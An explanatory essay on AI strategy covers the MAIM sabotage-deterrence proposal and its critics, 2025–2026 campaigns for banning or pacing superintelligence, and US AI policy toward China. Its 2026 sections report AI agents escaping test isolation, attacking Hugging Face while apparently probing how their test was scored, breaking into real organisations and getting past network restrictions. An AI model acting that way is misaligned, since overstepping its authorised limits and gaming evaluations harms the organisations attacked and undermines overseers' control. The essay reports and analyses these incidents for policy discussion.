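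A state would begin with mild measures and move up what the authors call an escalation ladder. It might first interfere with a project covertly, then openly launch cyberattacks on it, then strike its facilities, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous AI services away from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track chips from the factory to the data centre, much as they track uranium, and the United States and China would each be responsible for their own bloc. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces so that it does not fall far behind. A government could therefore keep developing AI, as long as it did not make an all-out bid for superintelligence.

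### Prediction and advice

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, both at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction about what states would do or a recommendation. Delaney later explained in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that it was both. The prediction is that no country will build superintelligence alone, because its rivals will threaten or sabotage it. The recommendation is to keep this situation stable, because the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while each can still stop the other. The director of CAIS Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, described the paper as "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

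Data centres were vulnerable to sabotage in 2025 but might not stay so, because a government could bury them, guard them better or spread the work among many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advised states not to fortify their AI projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. They also advised states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, tie threats to those activities, and accept inspections. This is a lot to ask of a government that believes the prediction, since it would have to leave its most valuable laboratories open to attack by its main rival.

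### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating nuclear response. The comparison is weak on four points.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Can a state see the trigger? | Usually, because missile launches are hard to miss | Often not, because progress is gradual and mostly hidden |
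| Does it work if the target spreads out or makes copies? | Yes, because cities can't move | Perhaps not, because developers can move training and store copies |
| How fast must a state act? | It can respond after the attack if its weapons survive | It has to act before the project succeeds |
| Is the damage lasting? | Yes | Often not, because developers can rebuild and restart |

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving his own views, considered the lack of a clear trigger the plan's main flaw. Hendrycks had suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But AI takes over research bit by bit, so a country can always take one more small step without obviously crossing the line. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. Its own developers can't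 reliably predict its abilities, and foreign spies would know even less.

The authors hoped that threats would give states enough leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis pointed out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to act on a trigger it can't detect without those inspections. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, made a similar criticism. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* counts this problem among the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy.

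Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the power grid to find out how destructive it would have to be. This example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory could automate its research without outsiders noticing. They also suggested that a state could use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. Elsewhere in the essay, they wrote that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. Fear of sabotage may deter a government that can't identify the attacker, but a warning is of little use if the government doesn't know who sent it or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault.

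Critics also doubted that sabotage would work against a dispersed project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. AI hardware may be harder to disable, since it can differ from site to site and belong to several organisations. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) concluded that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, as Mazarr recalled in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

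Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the most advanced systems still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A developer could protect itself, but only by spending time and money that it needs for research. This is a good argument about training a new system, but it is less convincing once the system exists, because someone can store a copy of the model elsewhere and run it on whatever chips survive. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that a rival could steal the model instead of destroying it, which would also narrow the gap.

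How long a rival has to act depends on how quickly automated research would produce a superintelligence. Abecassis feared this might happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja said most projections put it at months to years. Rehman and colleagues warned that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. The prediction holds only if progress is slow enough for a rival to react but fast enough to create a frightening lead. Delaney thought months to years would probably satisfy both conditions.

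Finally, sabotage may only delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis described war games in which the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but carried on, and he had not yet seen even physical attacks halt AI development, though he acknowledged that the sample was small. The two countries' relative positions may hardly change, since a country that is six months ahead keeps that lead if each side delays the other by a year.

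A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to a system with better inspections. They also objected to judging MAIM by the standards of MAD, because it relies on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliation. They compared it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them. Mazarr thought the comparison with MAD was backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, while MAIM would make the threat of striking first permanent.

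### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Sabotage might have to be very reliable to deter a government from seeking dominance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values dominance at 100, neither side seeking it at 40, and a failed attempt at 30, because the investment is wasted. If the attempt has a probability *p* of surviving sabotage, it is worth 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*). That is more than 40 when *p* is above about 14%, so holding back is the better choice only if sabotage succeeds at least roughly 86% of the time. A cautious government might hold back even if sabotage were less reliable than that, as Abecassis noted, but one that feared being dominated by a rival might make the attempt even if sabotage were more reliable.

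Rehman and colleagues argued that even a believable threat might not work, because a government that halts its programme loses it just as it would if a rival destroyed it. In the example, holding back would then also be worth 30, so any chance of success would justify the attempt. The objection leaves out what a government gains if its rival also stops. But each side has to believe that the other has stopped, which again raises the problem of inspection.

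Hendrycks and Khoja thought that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend resources protecting itself, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja did not say what the rivals should do after that, beyond considering "sober next steps".

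Sabotage could also lead to war. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney thought China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Covert, limited sabotage would be safer for China but less likely to stop the project. Abecassis likewise argued that if sabotage can't reliably stop a project, a state has to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

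RAND's researchers feared that both sides would study each other's AI progress with near-paranoid intensity and could end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, since a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might consider a preventive war anyway. They are right that fear of a rival's AI does not depend on a doctrine, but the doctrine could add to the danger, because a government that has publicly promised to attack at a certain point may find it harder to hold back when its intelligence about a rival is uncertain.

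Hendrycks and Khoja also disagreed with RAND's researchers about who would be the aggressor. They considered the threat of sabotage self-defence against a bid for total power, while Rehman and colleagues called it "unilateral and coercive". Wildeford and Delaney observed that most governments regard training an AI system as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. Norms can change, as Hendrycks and Khoja said, and mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the side that attacked first under the old norms would probably look like the aggressor to everyone else.

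Delaney put numbers on the main steps, taking the United States as the leader:

- **China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence:** 70%.
- **If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months:** 60%.
- **If both happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war:** 60%.

Multiplied together, these estimates give the prediction about a 25% chance of coming true. Raising each to 80% would give 51%, so someone who disagreed modestly with a few of them could find the prediction more likely than not. The estimates are Delaney's own judgements, and he noted that the steps affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce American response. China might also overlook the danger, because a larger share of its influential figures than in the United States doubt that today's language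 models can lead to superintelligence.

### Later versions

Researchers later proposed changes that point in opposite directions. Abecassis wanted to move the trigger for sabotage much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could see these more easily than they could judge an AI system's abilities. This rule would prevent countries from developing advanced AI at all, instead of stopping them at the last moment, so some of the technology's benefits would be lost.

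Under a 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence, a new international organisation would concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities. The organisation could cut off access to its computers, and member states could also use shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervene on their own. The aim is to stop any one country, or the organisation itself, from using the facilities to seize power. France, Britain and the European Union could start such a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. Giving several governments an off-switch makes it harder to seize power secretly, but it also raises the chance of a mistaken or self-interested shutdown. The two leading countries would have to give up much more than they would under MAIM. Announcing in advance what might provoke intervention would put pressure on reluctant states.

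RAND's researchers mostly preferred to protect AI projects. Kreps and colleagues reported that Karl Mueller, in the 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House, described three ways to avert an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and offering rivals reassurance or rewards for not attacking. Punishment is the least suitable against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. David Frelinger and Mueller (2026) developed the first approach further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which proposed making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter a conflict and avoid disruption to its progress.

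Mazarr combined resilience with reassurance in a plan he called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he accepted that promises alone would not remove distrust. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep up with its rivals, and disperse and fortify its infrastructure.

Whether this is safer than MAIM depends mainly on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expected it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so neither side would face sudden defeat. In that case, neither has much reason to threaten a preventive strike, and stronger defences reassure both. If one country could suddenly pull far ahead, the same defences would look like preparations for doing so, which is the security dilemma again. A promise not to attack would then matter most and be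 hardest to keep.

### Whether any government has adopted it

In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states, apart from imposing export controls, were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Mazarr, writing after the September exchange with critics, judged that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM yet. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay ahead. By most accounts, Chinese experts did not expect to face a serious strategic disadvantage soon.

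Covert sabotage may leave no public evidence, so Abecassis's observation does not rule it out. Hendrycks and Khoja also pointed out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. But planning an attack is different from having a policy of deterrence, which works only if the other side knows what it must not do. Better evidence of such a policy would be a warning from one government to another, public or private, that named an AI activity and threatened a response.

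### How both camps could claim the idea

MAIM appeals to supporters of restraint because it could slow a government that would never stop out of goodwill. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had written in *Time* that countries enforcing a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives to racing. They argue that a credible threat could persuade a rival not to race and so give both sides a reason to cooperate.

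Supporters of dominance can point to the rest of the strategy, which calls for stronger armed forces, a competitive economy and controls on chips. They can also support threatening China with sabotage while refusing to let China threaten the United States in the same way. Wildeford and Delaney described how this might work, with the United States fortifying its AI projects, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They called this risky, but thought it kept a decisive American victory possible and was not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

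The two groups would therefore disagree about how well to protect American laboratories. According to Delaney, someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity. Someone who preferred the race would want the opposite. Weak cybersecurity also conflicts with nonproliferation, because criminals may find it easier to steal from a laboratory that a foreign government can break into. A data centre could in principle keep criminals out while remaining exposed to a foreign state's missiles, but then the state would have to use the kind of attack most likely to start a war.

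## The return of calls for restraint, 2025 and 2026

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would restrain governments through fear, even without any agreement. From September 2025, several campaigns asked for restraint by law or agreement instead. Some wanted to ban superintelligence, and others wanted to forbid only particular dangers, such as AI control of nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would end the leading AI companies' most ambitious research, while most of them could accept a rule about nuclear weapons without changing their plans. In 2026 employees and heads of these companies began to ask for "pacing", which means letting systems become more capable only as fast as safety work can keep up.

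### Prohibition

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose the goals that result. They thought a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would use up what humans need to live, and that nobody would get a second attempt. They wanted an international authority to monitor AI chips, and suggested making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They set the limit this low because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous system would need.

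The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The proposed prohibition had no fixed length, unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023. The signatories did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met or who would enforce the prohibition.

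MIRI researchers proposed the missing enforcement measures in a draft treaty that November. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the level at which Joe Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. Inspectors would therefore have to watch far more sites than under OpenAI's 2023 plan. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, because they would weaken the limit.

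By late 2026, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had taken up the demand with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban goes further than the 2025 statement, whose signatories could disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

### Limits on named dangers

More than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates and a few employees of leading AI companies, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, and to back the agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Their examples included control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of people, and systems that copy themselves without permission. They suggested several ways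 to enforce the limits but left the choice to governments.

Some of these limits would be much easier to keep than others. An army can decide not to connect an AI system to its missiles. But a developer that forbids its systems to copy themselves or break into other computers can't be sure they will obey, because it trains their behaviour instead of programming it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following summer without anyone at the company telling them to. A rule against such actions might therefore require developers to hold back any system whose behaviour they can't predict, which is close to what advocates of pacing want.

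### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February 2026. Since 2023, it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. It dropped this promise in a revised policy that took effect on 24 February, and said it would consider delaying development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work.

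Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The follower in the 2013 race model reasons the same way, and the argument is sound as long as rivals would carry on. But a promise based on it lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Dario Amodei later wrote that American companies at the frontier were "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, Anthropic would seldom have a lead large enough to trigger even the weaker commitment.

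### Incidents and pauses in the summer of 2026

By June, Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, a statement quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thought this might happen within two years, according to To Vima. The company planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American. OpenAI said that week that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

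In July the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That month over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP, a think tank. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research, but signing did not commit anyone to using those tools. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a chosen level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. The group's plan for 2040 began with an international agreement, but the group now thought domestic rules might be a better place to start.

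The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to *AI 185 preference cascade*, OpenAI had also kept quiet about an earlier "Wiki Incident", so outsiders learned of the problem later than they might have.

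Other companies had similar, mostly smaller failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations since April during badly configured tests, and it reported a fourth case in September. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published the essay in August.

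OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in August to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good results. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Early in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

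### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack did little harm, so this was a forecast about future systems. It assumed that capabilities would grow faster than the means to control them, which he wanted pacing to prevent.

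He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
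- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators matter for the other two steps because a company will be reluctant to slow down unless someone can confirm that its competitors have slowed down too.

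Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's concerns, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, not a product.

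Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with some exemptions. On 20 September an agent in a training run had got past the company's network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, but the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

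### The proposals of November

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote MAIM with two others and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He rejected the idea that such a system was inevitable and engineers only had to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

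Wang's main new evidence was an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude model. Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports that mathematicians were still checking the proof, although ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treats the problem as solved. Wang reasoned that AI could soon automate AI research because such research is much less intellectually demanding than the proof. Even if the proof is correct, this does not quite follow, because by Wang's own account AI still lacks practical know-how and the ability to run experiments, and AI research needs a lot of both.

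He asked the industry to leave its "default path" but proposed no treaty or law. His most specific suggestion, taken from Zuckerberg, was that laboratories should use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI. A fixed share would be a weak limit, because a company that reserves 80% of its computing power for customers and then quadruples the total also has four times as much for self-improvement.

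OpenAI and Amodei both gave more detail on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a system that shared its makers' aims could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

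They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower figures being better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. But the result depends on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, and Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. He also acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore make its systems much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI wanted to use other tests too, but it left open who would enforce the limits.

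In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require only the leading developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training, internal use, or release of a dangerous model. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the agency would also set capability levels that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to caps on computing power but proposed no figures.

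### Comparison with 2014 and 2023

| | 2014 to 2017 | 2023 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Philosophers and researchers, later joined by some executives | A non-profit and thousands of researchers; company heads signed only the extinction statement | Campaigners and scientists for a ban; company heads and employees for pacing; some members of Congress |
| Main evidence | Arguments and a mathematical model | GPT-4 and expectations of what would follow | Attacks by AI agents, and AI's growing part in AI research |
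| What they would stop | Cutting corners on safety | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Superintelligence, named dangers, or progress that outruns safety work |

The evidence changed most. In 2014 Nick Bostrom had to reason about machines that did not exist, and in 2023 a sceptic could point out that no chatbot had done anything like what the signatories of that year's letter feared. By September 2026 several companies had admitted that their systems had attacked real organisations. Amodei said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from models too weak to be dangerous. Defenders of the 2023 letter could answer that work on the shared standards and audits it asked for could have begun with weaker models.

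The company heads' views on what they would stop have changed less. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and because he believed people could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei did not explain this belief or how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong. Zvi also wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he mainly objects to stopping alone or would refuse a pause even under a perfectly verified treaty with China.

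### Whether the industry needs to slow down

Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A month earlier he had called concentration of power the greatest risk of AI. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposed distributing superintelligence widely so that each person could direct it. His concern about concentrated power is a serious argument against any scheme that leaves a few approved companies in charge, given the risk of a sudden coup.

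But the incidents of 2026 involved systems that nobody was directing properly, and giving such systems to more people would not make them easier to control. The Muse delay shows that a company can be careful without a joint agreement, but its competitors may not all do the same. Platformer pointed out that Zuckerberg's proposals also suited Meta's business, since he wanted faster approval for data centres and legal protection for training on other companies' models.

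### Whether a slowdown would help China

Amodei hoped that slowing down would give researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. Yet he estimated that American laboratories are at times only six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States slowed down by a year and China kept its present pace, China would catch up or take the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore wanted to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American models. These steps might slow China too, particularly if its developers depend on copying American advances.

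They also make the third step harder. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Zvi thought Amodei was still too worried, because China might catch up with the best American models without being able to advance much beyond them. That is plausible while China is short of chips, but it is less reassuring to people who think a model at the American level would already be dangerous.

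IFP recommended that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. This would allow the two governments to slow down later without either having to go first. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warned that Anthropic had understated how hard the technology would be to control.

### Whether the leaders want their rivals held back

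In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, was winning, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. If all companies slow down together, the leader keeps its position and its existing products keep earning money. Karpf concluded that the industry should not regulate itself. Amodei agreed in November that self-regulation was not enough, and he asked for a law that would also bind Anthropic.

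His company's lobbying did not always match his essays. An Anthropic draft bill that became public in October would have overridden state AI laws, but in November he argued that states should be free to go further than a federal law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said Anthropic's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, according to Diario TI.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raised a more practical doubt, about the delay Amodei announced in his second essay, published 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.) Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and Anthropic released several new models that autumn. But Anthropic had already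 disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The delay is therefore probably real, though it is much harder to tell how much Anthropic lost by it.

OpenAI's pause is somewhat better evidence against the suspicion that only the leader gains from restraint. The company stopped work on its most capable models while others continued, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. It then used that disadvantage to argue for common standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But the pause followed serious failures of its own, so OpenAI may also have been protecting itself from regulators and lawsuits.

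### Which promises the companies have kept

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR reported that the company's progress in AI capabilities had almost doubled in a year, largely because it was using its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Zvi judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access of an employee, because both had trade secrets to protect. An evaluator with partial access can still find problems, but is less able to assure a competitor that nothing is hidden.

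Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei called this an experiment and admitted it was much less than he wanted the law to require. If a laboratory trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of that research for about 12% of the time before the next, compared with 50% to 75% under the proposed law. In both cases the laboratory could keep using its older models, so progress would slow by less than these percentages.

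OpenAI continued to work on more capable systems after the September pause, and by the end of November it had rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as high in its capacity for self-improvement. The companies had not agreed on a common limit, and both OpenAI's thresholds and Amodei's law were still proposals. A month before the deadline in the call for red lines, governments had not reached the proposed agreement. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted Wang's essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, adding that this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA.

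## How the Trump administration combined a race to win with talks with Beijing

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to win the AI race, and he opposed most of the limits that advocates of restraint wanted. By November 2026 his officials were also talking to China about the dangers of AI. They saw no contradiction, because the talks did not limit how fast either country could develop it. Officials argued more about what winning meant, especially whether to sell China American chips.

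### The administration's case for dominance

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

Vice-President JD Vance took the argument abroad on 11 February, at an AI summit in Paris that followed the one at Bletchley. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He wanted other countries to build on American AI, argued that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and warned governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

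The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. It opens with Trump's statement that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compared the contest to the space race, but the comparison does not fit their main argument because companies' competition for customers has no finishing line.

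The plan made more than 90 recommendations, including research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of whether the most powerful models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It proposed no licences, caps or waiting periods. Leopold Aschenbrenner had wanted to use part of an American lead to work on safety, but the plan did not reserve any of it for that. It treated international bodies mainly as places where the United States should counter Chinese influence.

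### How officials used DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. Sacks thought Biden had hampered American companies without considering whether China would do the same to its own.

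R1 was good evidence that Chinese developers were close behind, but it did little to show that safety rules had held Americans back, because Biden's order had mostly required companies to report on their largest models and share test results. China also had its own rules, including security assessments for many public chatbots.

Both sides of the argument over chips could also cite R1 as evidence. DeepSeek had trained its models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls. Supporters of tighter controls concluded that the limits had been too loose, while opponents concluded that controls could not stop good engineers and only made American companies lose customers. Anyone could download R1 for free, so developers around the world might start building on Chinese models. The action plan encouraged American companies to release open models as well, partly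 for their "geostrategic value".

### Two meanings of winning

One group in Washington thought winning meant having far more computing power than China, and so wanted the United States to deny China advanced chips. Another group, including Sacks and Nvidia, wanted the whole world to run on American technology. The action plan offered both groups some support. It recommended selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and tightening export controls on adversaries. In May 2025 the administration had already scrapped Biden's planned limits on chip exports to most of the world and backed enormous data centres in the Gulf. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether American companies should sell to China.

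Sacks measured success by the American share of the world market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure that May. On this view, Chinese developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch, Nvidia could spend what it earned from them on research, and its Chinese rival Huawei would lose customers it needed in order to improve. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

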